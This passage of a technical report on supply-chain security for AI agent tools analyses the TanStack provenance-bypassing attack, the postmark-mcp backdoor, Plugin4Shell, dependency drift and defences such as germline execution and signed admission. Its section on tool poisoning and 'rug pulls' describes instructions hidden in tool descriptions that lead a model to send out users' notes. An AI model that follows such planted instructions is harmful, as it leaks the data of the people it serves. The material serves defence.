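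A more basic objection came from a commenter called lrvick, who described buying the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. Whoever owns the domain can receive the author's password reset emails, and this package reached about 70,000 companies. If the author no longer reads that address or watches the account, a 72-hour freeze only delays the attacker. lrvick wants authors to sign packages with their own keys, which someone who buys a domain doesn't get. Linux distributions have done this since the 1990s, and lrvick complained that npm has rejected it for a decade.

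Another commenter, acdha, replied that Linux distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can publish updates and because updates take time to reach users. If attackers control the build system, it will sign their packages too. The axios case supports part of this reply. The attacker had remote access to the maintainer's computer and would probably have stolen any signing key stored there. A key on a hardware device that needs a physical touch would have been much harder for the attacker to use.

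Author signatures would also bring back the problems with missing and expired keys that PGP had on PyPI and Maven Central. Much of a cooldown's appeal is that authors don't have to do anything. One commenter added that it gives scanners more time and doesn't depend on detection rules staying ahead of attackers.

InfoQ points out that users get only the moderate changes automatically, while trusted and staged publishing, which offer the strongest protection, remain optional for each project.

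## Malicious releases that carried valid provenance

A verifier that required provenance would have refused all 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed. But on 11 May 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. These versions had valid provenance from TanStack's own repository and release workflow, and a verifier that followed every step of SLSA's procedure could have accepted them.

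### How the attacker got into the release workflow

The attacker did not steal a password or an npm token, and did not change the code in TanStack's official repository. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), by Tanner Linsley, describes how three weaknesses combined:

1. The attacker made a copy of TanStack's repository and proposed a change from it. GitHub normally waits for a maintainer's approval before it runs a new contributor's code. But one TanStack workflow, which measured the size of the finished libraries, used a trigger called `pull_request_target`. This trigger skips the approval and treats the job as part of the official repository, so the workflow ran the attacker's code.
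2. GitHub keeps a cache of downloaded packages for each repository, which makes later builds faster. The attacker's code put altered files into TanStack's cache, under the label that the release workflow would look up next. Two minutes after GitHub saved the cache, the attacker reset the proposed change to match the official code and closed it. Anyone who looked at the proposal afterwards would have seen no changes.
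3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's programs. They read GitHub's identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish straight to npm.

According to SLSA, the attacker also used the token to get a genuine Sigstore certificate in the name of TanStack's release workflow. The maintainers accepted a second fix a minute after the first, so the workflow ran twice. Each run published one malicious version of every affected package, for a total of 84 versions in about six minutes.

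TanStack had tried to guard against untrusted code by giving the size-measuring job read-only permissions, but those permissions do not stop a job from saving to the cache. A researcher had described this kind of cache attack in 2024. The attacker copied the token-reading script from an attack in March 2025.

When someone installed an affected version, the malware collected their credentials for GitHub, npm and cloud services. It then looked up other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. SLSA reports that the worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The attackers call the campaign Mini Shai-Hulud. The security company Socket dates its start to 29 April, according to heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*.

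Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the victims. In its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company says the malware ran on its build machines at 19:21 UTC, about a minute after the first malicious versions appeared. Grafana Labs replaced the credentials it thought had leaked but missed one. Someone used it to copy all of the company's code repositories and demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. An outside researcher had reported the malware to TanStack by about 19:50, so a one-day cooldown on new releases would probably have prevented the breach.

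### What the attestations recorded

The attestations were accurate, but they left out everything that mattered:

| What the attestations recorded | What they left out |
|---|---|
| A GitHub-hosted machine ran the build | The attacker's programs were running on the same machine |
| The source repository was `TanStack/router` | The build also loaded files from the poisoned cache |
| The workflow was `release.yml` on the main branch | The workflow's publishing step never ran, and the attacker's program uploaded the packages itself |

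The TanStack attacker had an identity token for the real repository, so a check for the expected repository would have passed. SLSA acknowledges that checks for the expected builder and workflow would also have passed. Trust on first use would not have exposed the attack either, because the identity was the same as on earlier releases.

Reading the recorded commit would not have exposed the malware either, because the malicious code never entered the official source. A reviewer would presumably have found only the maintainers' fix.

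The attacker also made part of the malware look as if it came from TanStack's repository. According to GitHub's security advisory on the attack, *GHSA-G7CV-RXG3-HMPX* (2026), the malicious packages downloaded code from an address that began with `github:tanstack/router`. GitHub makes commits from any copy of a repository available under the original's address, so the attacker only had to upload the code to their own copy. A launch command for an agent tool could likewise name the official repository but fetch a stranger's code.

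### The failed runs

The malware broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step and GitHub marked both release runs as failed. Even so, the runs had published new versions to npm. The SLSA project points out that an alert for releases from failed runs would have caught these versions within minutes, but standard verifiers do not check a run's status.

The first malicious versions reached npm at 19:20:39, and the run failed eight seconds later. If npm had checked the run's status during the upload, it would have found the run still in progress. GitHub had already recorded the failure by the time the malware ran at Grafana Labs, so an installer that checked the status first could have refused the package.

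A more careful attacker would have avoided this check by leaving the tests intact. Linsley considers the broken tests lucky and thinks the attack could otherwise have gone unnoticed for hours longer. The check could also block good releases, for example if a workflow publishes a package correctly and then fails while posting the release notes.

Another option, from TanStack's postmortem, is to detect releases that come from an unexpected step of the workflow. This would have caught the direct uploads even if the tests had passed. But an attacker who controls files on the build machine could alter the package and let the normal step publish it.

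### Build Level 2 or Level 3

According to several reports, the malicious packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. The project is right, because the builds failed Level 3's isolation requirement in two ways, either of which rules out that level. On GitHub, an outsider's test job could alter the cache that the release workflow used, and code inside the release workflow could reach the token needed for signing.

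SLSA also says that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this attack. That is true almost by definition, because the Level 3 requirements forbid cache poisoning. To reach Level 3 on GitHub, a project like TanStack currently has to build with a shared workflow that its developers did not write. The project then depends on whoever controls that workflow, and an attacker who took it over could reach every project that uses it. Level 3 also would not have fixed the risky trigger, which attackers can use to steal other credentials.

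If hosts had required Level 3 for agent tools and applied it correctly, they would have refused the malicious TanStack releases, but also every genuine release with npm's built-in provenance, including those of MCP servers. If they had required Level 2, they would have accepted both. A host that believed the reports and credited npm's provenance with Level 3 would have accepted the malicious releases even under the Level 3 rule.

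GitHub has since closed the route the attacker used. In June 2026, it released a version of its standard tool for fetching source code that, by default, blocks common ways of running an outsider's code with the official repository's privileges (GitHub, 2026). Later that month, GitHub also stopped workflows with low-trust triggers from writing to the main branch's cache, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*. TanStack removed the risky trigger and turned off its build caches, according to heise's *After cyberattacks*.

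Attackers have continued to publish malware with valid provenance:

- In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of a code-generating tool, all with valid provenance. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* found that the malware could republish itself on RubyGems and PyPI as well as npm.
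- In September, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, described another compromised npm package with valid provenance.
- In October, Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reported that npm's earlier practice of identifying approved repositories by name had left more than 1,500 packages open to attack.

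### Source attestations

SLSA recommends that verifiers also require source attestations, which record how each commit entered the repository. These would probably not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the maintainers had accepted both fixes in the normal way.

Source attestations are more useful when an attacker changes the official source. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* that an attack that began with a compromised GitHub account had spread malware across hundreds of packages. If a project requires a second person to approve each change, an attacker with one stolen account would have to deceive or compromise a second maintainer to get an attestation that a malicious change was approved.

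### Independent rebuilding

Another remedy is for someone else to rebuild the package from the recorded source and compare the results. A rebuilder with its own machines would not have loaded TanStack's poisoned cache, so its packages would have lacked the malware. The difference would have shown that something was wrong.

Solarin and colleagues tested how often such a comparison works. They wrote software that tried to automatically rebuild the latest release of 34,005 packages from crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems. The software looked for the source commit and the right build tools, ran the standard build commands for the package's language, and compared the result with the published file. It did not rerun the project's own release workflow, partly because an attacker might have tampered with it.

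They counted a rebuild as a match if the two files were identical, or if they differed only in packaging details or in content that does not run, such as documentation. These are the results for packages without provenance. The last column multiplies the other two:

| Registry | Rebuilds that finished | Finished rebuilds that matched | Share of all sampled packages that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
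| crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

Packages with provenance did better. On npm, 72.4% of their rebuilds finished and 73.2% of those matched, so about 53% matched overall. A host that required a matching rebuild would still have rejected nearly half of the npm packages that had provenance.

Most of this improvement came from how the projects that adopt provenance build their software, rather than from provenance itself. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages without using the recorded commit, the share that matched changed by less than four percentage points on every registry.

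#### Why rebuilds fail

The most common obstacle for packages without provenance was finding the right source commit. For packages with provenance, the commit was known, and most of the remaining failures came from builds that crashed or lacked a required component.

Many finished rebuilds differed from the published file for harmless reasons. Apart from the release workflow changes described earlier, the most common reason was a different version of a build tool or dependency, which accounted for 47 of the 185 causes the researchers identified. For example, the published version of the Python package tidesurf was built with version 3.2.3 of a tool that generates C code, while the rebuild used version 3.2.6, which generated slightly different code. Timestamps accounted for another 18 differences. Packages that contain compiled code were especially hard to match because the result depends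 on the compiler and its settings.

The researchers tried rerunning the original workflow for 210 packages from crates.io and npm, which improved the result for only five. Even packages that were easy to rebuild with the standard commands failed about nine times in ten. Rerunning the workflow would also be a poor security check, since a tampered workflow could add the same malware again.

Google runs a similar service, OSS Rebuild, which relies partly on build instructions prepared for individual packages. On 600 popular packages from crates.io, npm and PyPI, the researchers' software matched 55% and Google's matched 26%. Google's did better on the npm packages it already supported, matching 46% compared with 39% for the researchers' software. For 39% of the 600 packages, neither produced a match.

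Better software, or a person fixing failed builds by hand, would match more packages than these figures show. But the figures would be lower if the study had included packages with no link to a public repository, which nobody can rebuild from source. The researchers also caution that the differences they ignored are not necessarily harmless.

#### What a host could do with the results

A failed match is weak evidence of an attack because so many legitimate packages also fail. It would be stronger evidence if all of a package's earlier releases had matched, but the study covered only each package's latest release, so it doesn't show how often results change between releases. Solarin and colleagues suggest that registries start by publishing rebuild results and warnings, and later set stricter requirements for critical packages. They also want build services to record the exact tools they use,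 which would remove one of the main causes of mismatches.

SLSA mentions a different approach, in which users install the rebuilder's copy instead of the original. The copy does not have to match the original, but users have to trust the rebuilder. Malware in the source, or in a dependency that both builds download, would end up in both copies.

### A malicious author: postmark-mcp

No builder or rebuilder can help if the source is malicious. The backdoor in postmark-mcp, the fake email server described earlier, was a single added line of code. According to The Hacker News (2025), the line first appeared in version 1.0.16, on 17 September 2025.

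Koi, the security company that found the backdoor, warned that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but this one turned malicious about two days after version 1.0.0, which Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates to 15 September. The package had disappeared from npm by 25 September, up to eight days after the backdoor appeared, so even a seven-day cooldown might not have been long enough. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, based on a guess that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use.

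The package's settings file named no source repository, so it probably had no provenance. If the publisher had put the code in a public GitHub repository and released it with GitHub Actions, the provenance would have correctly recorded the repository, the workflow and the commit that contained the backdoor. An isolated builder would have produced the same package, and an independent rebuild could have matched it. Source attestations would also have passed if the publisher had set the repository's rules.

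#### Tracing the code

Provenance would still have helped investigators. When Snyk wrote its analysis, it did not know whether the attacker had broken into Postmark's official repository, which had just disappeared from GitHub. Provenance that listed a different repository would have been strong evidence that the package was a copy. Postmark later confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package.

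The provenance record would also have been hard to erase. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation, but removing an entry from Sigstore's log would have left evidence. The log identifies the commit but doesn't store the code, so the publisher could still have hidden the source by deleting the repository.

Provenance would have added less about who was responsible. Snyk traced the package to an npm account with 31 other packages without needing provenance. GitHub accounts can also be fake, as those behind the malicious Oura server were. The risk of being identified does not deter everyone, either. Koi believed the publisher of postmark-mcp was a software engineer using their real name, with a history of legitimate projects.

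#### Limiting impersonation

Provenance is better at stopping people from passing off their code as someone else's. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) listed a malicious npm package, `mcp-server-postgres`, that imitated the official Postgres MCP server. A host that required its Postgres tool to come from the official repository would have refused the package, whether or not it carried provenance.

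A company could base that expectation on a vendor's official documentation. Postmark, for example, now warns users to avoid any package presented as Postmark's that does not appear there.

This protection does not cover original tools written by a malicious author. If the publisher of postmark-mcp had built an email server under a new name, there would have been no official repository to compare it with.

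## What an attestation of a package leaves out when the package is an agent tool

A package's attestation covers only one file, even when the author is honest and the package passes every provenance check. An agent tool usually involves more. The installer fetches dependencies separately, the model reads descriptions that the program sends while running, and some tools run on a remote computer.

Most MCP servers do not have a package to attest. In *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, Schipper (2026) counted 74,101 servers in an index that Schipper runs. Only 5,143 of them were on npm or PyPI, and 2,122 of those (41%) had a build attestation. Schipper describes the servers outside those two registries as repositories that users clone and run. A host that required provenance would refuse about 97% of the index, although many of those repositories probably have few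 users. The 41% attestation rate falls between the rates that Santos-Grueiro found for random and popular npm packages.

### Dependencies that change between launches

A user can pin an MCP server by naming one exact version or commit in the launch command, but this does not necessarily pin its dependencies. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports on tests by James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company. On a workstation in Corelight's lab, a server pinned to one release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

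The launcher, uvx, caused this. The project had a lock file with digests, but uvx skipped it and used the package's list of requirements to choose about 60 packages from PyPI again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. It did not rebuild the environment at every launch, but Corelight still found 19 different builds of that one release in uvx's cache, about one every two days.

In the attacks that Santos-Grueiro studied, malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. If a workstation rebuilds its environment at a random time every two days, it has about a 6% chance of installing a malicious release of a dependency that stays online that long. A company with 50 such workstations would very probably install it on at least one. The provenance for the server's own package would stay valid, because that package never changed.

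Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry. The sample was not random, and some of the 23 fetch dependencies only at installation, so they change less often than servers that fetch them at every launch.

Bundling the dependencies with the server would fix this. Corelight froze five servers by installing each one once from a lock file with digests, launching the installed copy directly, and turning off update checks. The five servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and their package lists never changed. A server's author can do the same for every user by publishing a bundle or container image that already contains the dependencies, so one digest and one attestation cover the server and its dependencies.

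*Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP*, by Stacklok, a company that makes software for running MCP servers, recommends container images and lock files. It warns that accepting even a narrow range of versions is risky, because attackers have published malware as minor updates. But a lock file in the repository would not have helped on Corelight's workstation, because the launcher ignored it.

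If a dependency is malicious on the day of the build, the bundle includes the malware and still gets valid provenance. Bundled packages also go out of date. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages, some of them important for security, were older than the ones uvx would have fetched that day. Lagermann checks his servers for known flaws every night and updates them the next morning. Few volunteer authors are likely to do that, and users of a bundle have to wait for its author to publish each fix.

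### Coding agents that did not confirm the pinned commit

Coding agents such as Claude Code can install plugins, many of which contain agent tools. These plugins often come straight from a Git repository. In August 2026, GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* announced a shared format that combines MCP servers with skills, which are written instructions for the agent. A plugin marketplace can pin each plugin to a commit that somebody has reviewed.

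*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR in September 2026, describes a flaw in how four coding agents installed plugins pinned to a specific commit. The agents requested the pinned commit but didn't check that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make an agent install different code without the victim clicking anything, and the agent would still show the pinned commit as installed.

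The attacker could be the plugin's author, or someone who had stolen the author's account or taken over the repository. AIR had earlier reported on 925 skills that were hijacked through repository takeovers while people were using them.

Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026), a news report, gives the status of each agent in late September:

| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
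| Codex (OpenAI) | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | No fix |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared this with the vendors' pages. OpenAI's list of changes mentions the new check, but Anthropic's release notes do not, so users who read those notes to decide when to update would have had no reason to hurry.

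The agents had left out the equivalent of the digest check in SLSA's procedure. Constantin says one line of code can fix this by comparing the installed code with the pin and stopping if they differ. AIR argues that marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem, because the agent does the fetching. AIR has a commercial interest, since it runs a marketplace and says its customers were not affected, but its argument is sound because a marketplace cannot check what ends up on the user's disk.

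Even a working pin guarantees only that the code is what somebody chose, not that the reviewer would have noticed malware in it. If the plugin connects to a remote server, the pin covers the server's address but not the program running there.

### Remote servers

When a tool runs on a remote server, the host has no file to compare with an attestation. Red Hat (2026) points out that an operator can change what the server returns without a commit or a review. The encrypted connection lets the host verify the server's domain, but not which program is responding. Even if the operator publishes provenance for the server's code, the host cannot tell whether the machine is running that code.

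Hardware-backed attestation could narrow this gap. Some processors can run a program in protected memory, which the machine's operator cannot normally read or change, and sign a digest of what they loaded. If the author of harbour-weather-mcp offered it as a remote service, the check could work like this:

1. The host sends a random number, so that the operator cannot reuse an old answer.
2. The processor signs a statement containing that number, the digest of the loaded program, and the public key that the program uses for its connections.
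3. The host checks the signature against the processor manufacturer's certificates.
4. The host looks for the same digest in a provenance attestation from `harbour-weather/mcp-server`.
5. If everything matches, the host sends its data over a connection that only the holder of that key can read.

This would link the running service to a source commit. But MCP requires nothing like this, so each host and operator would have to agree on a method. The operator would also have to publish the digest of every new version, and companies that keep their code private could offer provenance only for source that outsiders cannot inspect.

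The host would still have to trust the processor. Researchers have broken such protections with physical access to the machine, which the operator or its hosting company has. The digest also covers only the loaded program, not the databases it reads or the other services to which it passes the user's data.

Customers of some services would gain little from checking which version of the server is running. Sentry's customers, for example, already trust it with their error reports. They could reduce their risk more by giving the agent read-only access to a single project. That would limit what a changed server could do to their account, but Sentry could still keep whatever it received. Hardware-backed attestation would be more useful when a little-known operator's server handles other people's email.

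### Tool descriptions that change after approval

A tool's description can influence the model as well as inform it, because agent software "turns every string the server returns into reasoning input" (mcp.directory). Someone could add an instruction to the weather tool's description that the model include the user's recent notes in every request. The model might follow it, and the tool would then receive the notes without any change to its code. This kind of attack is called tool poisoning.

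A local server's tool descriptions are usually part of its package, so the package's digest covers them. But the server sends them to the host while it runs, and it could download new ones or switch to different ones after a month without changing the digest. The operator of a remote server can change them at any time.

In what security researchers call a "rug pull," a server redefines a tool after the user has agreed to it. *Exposed by Design* (2026) notes that the research defining this attack includes no large-scale data, so it is unclear how often it happens.

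Hosts could detect changed descriptions by hashing the tool definitions. When the user approves a server, the host would compute a digest of each tool's name, description and list of inputs. It would recompute the digests whenever the server sent its list of tools, and hide any changed tool from the model until someone approved the new version. The host would need to put the fields in a fixed order before hashing them, or harmless reordering would look like a change. This method works for both local and remote servers and requires no work from tool authors.

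One drawback is the number of approval requests. The servers in Schipper's index had an average of 3,657 releases a day, or about one per server every 20 days. A user with 30 typical tools would see one or two releases a day. Only some would change a description, but users who often have to approve small wording changes may stop reading them.

Hashing also cannot detect a description that was malicious from the start, or new code behind an unchanged description. It does not cover the results a tool returns, which the model also reads and which are supposed to differ between calls.

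### Signed tools that leak data

A tool can have the right code, dependencies and descriptions and still misuse what the agent gives it. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with MCP servers that had valid signatures from the expected publisher and did their advertised job, but also contained hidden code.

The main example is a tool that extracts text from scanned documents by sending them to an outside text-recognition service. The user's policy lets this service see invoices but not salary records. The agent first uses the tool to process a salary sheet locally, and code hidden in the tool saves a copy. When the agent later asks the tool to process an invoice, the code adds the salary sheet to the outgoing request.

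Neither a signature check nor a list of permitted destinations stops the leak, because the signature is valid and the destination is allowed. Aun and colleagues confirmed this with MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits which files and network addresses a tool can use. The four configurations that used its controls in the operating system's kernel blocked every attempt to send data directly to an unlisted address. But the salary sheet, which was sent to an allowed address, leaked in every trial under all seven configurations.

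#### Limiting what each copy of a tool can see

Aun and colleagues propose controlling the data instead of judging the code. The user's organisation gives each item of data a set of labels, such as "finance" or "hr", and gives each destination a clearance, which is the set of labels it may see. An item x may go to a destination d only if

ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)

where ℓ(x) is the item's labels and c(d) is the destination's clearance. The text-recognition service has the clearance {finance}, so it may receive the invoice but not the salary sheet, which has the label {hr}.

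The host enforces this rule with a method called germline execution. It loads the tool into a clean process, the germline, that never receives user data. For each call, it makes disposable copies of that process. Suppose a call involves both the invoice and the salary sheet:

1. The first copy receives only the invoice. A trusted program called the broker delivers this copy's requests to the text-recognition service.
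2. The second copy receives both documents and returns its result to the agent. The broker never delivers this copy's requests to the service, but compares them with the first copy's.
3. The host deletes both copies, so hidden code cannot save anything in memory for the next call.

If the two copies make different requests, the tool may be trying to leak the salary sheet, and the host can rerun the tool to find out. Aun and colleagues prove that what a destination receives cannot depend on data that the destination isn't cleared to receive. The proof assumes that the isolation works, that the germline contains no user data, and that the organisation's policy is correct. It does not cover information that a tool conveys through the timing of its requests.

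#### Results

The researchers wrote 52 malicious releases for five MCP servers and combined them into 51 test cases, which they ran three times under each defence. They put unique markers in the protected files and counted a leak whenever a marker reached a destination not cleared for it.

| Defence | Runs with a leak (of 153) |
|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
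| The same, with labels on the tool's replies | 108 (70.6%) |
| The same, with limits on files and network addresses | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a new process for each call | 15 (9.8%) |
| One disposable copy per call, holding all the data | 9 (5.9%) |
| Germline execution | 0 |

The signature check accepted every release, so it stopped none of the attacks. In the first-row runs without a leak, the hidden code disclosed nothing.

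Ordinary limits on file and network access prevented more than half of the leaks that remained after labelling. In a separate test, a language model generated 91 malicious versions of a note-reading tool. A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own address but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one. Such a list is incomplete but worth having, because many attackers would need to adapt to get past it.

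Germline execution also worked with four existing official MCP servers. Across 780 calls, they gave the same results as before, except for the time shown by a clock tool. The median time per call rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the time a language model takes to choose a tool.

The results come from testing a prototype for Python servers on Linux against attacks the researchers designed themselves. The larger obstacle is that someone has to label the data and decide what each destination may receive. A company may already classify its documents, but few people who use an agent at home do.

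The method also addresses only leaks, so it does not stop a tool from deleting files it is allowed to change or sending a harmful command to a permitted service. The backdoor in postmark-mcp, for instance, added a hidden recipient to emails that Postmark then delivered. Germline execution would probably have allowed this unless the policy treated each recipient as a separate destination.

Remote tools are harder still, because the host cannot copy a program that runs elsewhere. It must treat each reply as if it might contain anything the service was ever cleared to receive. In one test, this stopped a remote tool from leaking two protected items, but it also blocked three public posts by an honest tool, while ordinary labels blocked one.

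### Scanners that disagree

A host could also require a security scanner to check each tool's code for malware or flaws, but current scanners are too unreliable to be the only basis for allowing or blocking a tool. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 MCP servers and got more than 37,000 of them running well enough to test. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. Fewer than half of the alerts in a sample the researchers checked by hand were correct, and different scanners gave inconsistent results.

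A host that refused every server with an alert would therefore have almost no tools left. Schipper's scanner, however, puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. Much of the difference probably comes from what each scanner counts as a risk.

Scanners also miss real attacks. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two of them on 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. One, mcp-scan, detected only four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. Aun and colleagues disguised the code in their 52 malicious releases, and a scan then flagged only one. Running each release for three calls with decoy data exposed 28, but missed malicious code that ran only on a particular document or a later call.

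Code reviews by language models still need checking. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent searched 19,000 MCP servers and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent, using the same model, removed the obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. An agent using a different model then reviewed a random sample of 2,287 of these and accepted only 438, or 19%.

Some newer scanners are designed to reduce the model's errors. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes SCAN-MCP, which its developers ran on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. SCAN-MCP also uses a language model, but it adds filters and ties the analysis to the source code instead of just giving the model the raw repository. Such steps may reduce false alarms, but a scanner with few false alarms can still miss many problems. Most of these scanners also look mainly for accidental flaws, which are easier to recognise than deliberately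 hidden code.

Schipper also points out that many dashboards show the same green mark for a server that a scanner found clean and one that it never examined. Schipper's index labels the unexamined servers "insufficient evidence". In September 2026, this label applied to 1,944 servers that would otherwise have had good grades. Another 20,417 grades were out of date.

Signed scan results would help with this. An attestation could record the scanner, its version, the date and the digest of the scanned package, so a host could refuse packages that had never been scanned or had changed since the scan, though signing the results would not make them more accurate.

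A company with 30 approved tools can also have someone review each update. Bishop Fox, a security firm, recommends reviewing community packages before adopting them, pinning the reviewed version, and reviewing again before each update. Comparing the new version with the old one is much less work than reading the whole program. But small changes are easy to miss in a bundle with dozens of updated dependencies.

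## Where a check on agent tools could refuse to proceed

Someone who reviews an update can reject it, but a program still has to stop the agent from running it. Between a tool's author and the agent, there are five points where a program could do this:

| Checkpoint | What it can see | What it can refuse to do | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry, at publication | The package or listing, and the account that submitted it | Publish it | The author distributes the tool as a Git repository |
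| Installer, at download | The exact files, including dependencies | Install them | The user downloads the code another way |
| Host, at launch or connection | The launch command or web address, and the tool descriptions | Start the server, connect to it, or show a tool to the model | The user switches to another host |
| Operating system, when a program starts | The program file and its signature | Run it | The author supplies a script that an approved program runs |
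| Company gateway, on the network | Traffic to remote servers | Forward a connection or a tool call | The user runs a local server or uses a personal computer |

*MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of defences for MCP, places registries before the other checkpoints. It warns that if a registry admits a malicious tool, later layers may run it correctly and still cause harm.

### What the MCP Registry verifies

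The MCP Registry checks who owns a server's name and who owns its package. To list a server as `io.github.harbour-weather/mcp-server`, a publisher must log in to GitHub as harbour-weather or publish from a GitHub Actions workflow in one of that account's repositories, according to the registry's README on pkg.go.dev. If the name starts with a web domain, the publisher must prove control of that domain.

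The package check depends on the package type. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* requires the strings described earlier in npm and PyPI packages, a string in the README of packages from NuGet (the registry for Microsoft's .NET), and a label in container images. A single-file bundle only has to be on GitHub or GitLab, at a URL that contains "mcp".

The registry does not check provenance. It also leaves malware scanning to the package registries and to other directories that reuse its listings, according to Model Context Protocol.

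A tool name that starts with `io.github.harbour-weather` already identifies a GitHub account, so a host could require the package's provenance to come from a repository that account owns, without keeping a separate list. The check would reject a release that a thief uploaded from a laptop with a stolen npm token. It would not catch an impostor using their own account, and names based on web domains would still need a separate record of the expected repository.

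Some listings have no package to check. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026. Of the records for their 72,606 published versions, 73.1% listed a package and 35.9% listed a remote address. A rule about package provenance could not apply to the 26.9% with no package.

The registry also doesn't record tool descriptions, so it cannot detect changes to them. It does record remote addresses, and Kraishan found that 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had moved to a different host under the same name. Many of their operators had probably just changed hosting companies. A registry could ask the publisher to confirm such a move, but it would have no provenance to compare.

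Schipper found attestations for 41% of the MCP servers on npm and PyPI, which appears to be the only direct measurement of provenance among MCP servers. The share with SLSA build provenance may be lower, because PyPI mainly issues publish attestations.

If the MCP Registry refused listings without provenance, authors would have a reason to produce it. But the registry holds no code, so an unlisted author could still put an `npx` command in a README for users to paste.

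### ToolHive: checking at download

An installer determines exactly which files it will install, but npx and uvx don't check those files' attestations. ToolHive, Stacklok's program for running MCP servers in containers, does check attestations. *From unknown to verified* (Stacklok, June 2025) gives the example of a user who types `thv run github` to start GitHub's own MCP server. ToolHive verifies the container image's signatures and compares its provenance with expected values. Depending on the result and the user's setting, it starts the server, warns the user or blocks the server.

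The expected values come from a registry that Stacklok maintains. For GitHub's server, they are the repository `github/github-mcp-server`, the workflow file `docker-publish.yml`, a GitHub-hosted build machine and a certificate based on a GitHub identity token. Stacklok chose these values independently of whoever uploads the image, so an impostor's image would fail even if it had valid provenance from another repository. The registry entry does not specify a branch or tag, so a build from an experimental branch might pass.

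ToolHive shows that the whole procedure can work for agent tools, but when Stacklok described it, the default was to warn about unverified images. Users had to choose `enabled` to block them and could choose `disabled` to skip the check. Stacklok described the check only for servers in ToolHive's built-in registry, and a user who wants a different server can go back to `npx`.

The official MCP Registry could store the same few fields for each server. Radoslav Dimitrov, the engineer who wrote Stacklok's description, also helps maintain that registry.

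### Attested Tool-Server Admission: checking before a connection

A host can also refuse remote servers, which installers never see. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes that each server publish a signed document at a standard web address, and that the host check it before calling any tool. Metere's company, Enclawed, includes the system in its agent software. If the author of the weather server also ran it as a remote service, the document might look like this:

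```
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "harbour-weather.mcp",
  "publisher": "harbour-weather",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "clearance": "internal",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["mcp.harbour-weather.example"],
  "signerKeyId": "example-corp-2026",
  "signature": "kX3v..."
}
```

The `clearance` field gives the most sensitive level of data that the server may handle. In Metere's default scheme, the levels run from "public" (0) through "internal" (1) and "confidential" (2) to higher ranks. The host keeps a list of signing keys it trusts, with the levels each key may vouch for. It refuses the server at the first check that fails:

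1. The document is readable and describes an MCP server.
2. It has a signature and names the signing key.
3. The key is on the host's list.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The key may vouch for the stated level.
6. The signature is valid.
7. The server's level is at least as high as the host requires.
8. If the document lists permitted web addresses, the server's address is one of them.

The fifth check prevents a server from approving itself for more sensitive data. If the list allows the key `example-corp-2026` to approve servers only for internal data, that key cannot approve one for confidential data.

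Even after admitting a server, the host allows only the tools on a fixed list. Metere's example is Google's Gmail server, for which the list includes `search_threads` and `create_draft`. If a malicious email causes the model to call `delete_everything`, the host blocks the call before sending anything to Google. The host records each decision in a log designed to reveal later tampering.

The software has two modes. The strict one refuses a server that fails the checks, while the open one reports the failure and lets the host continue.

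#### The tests

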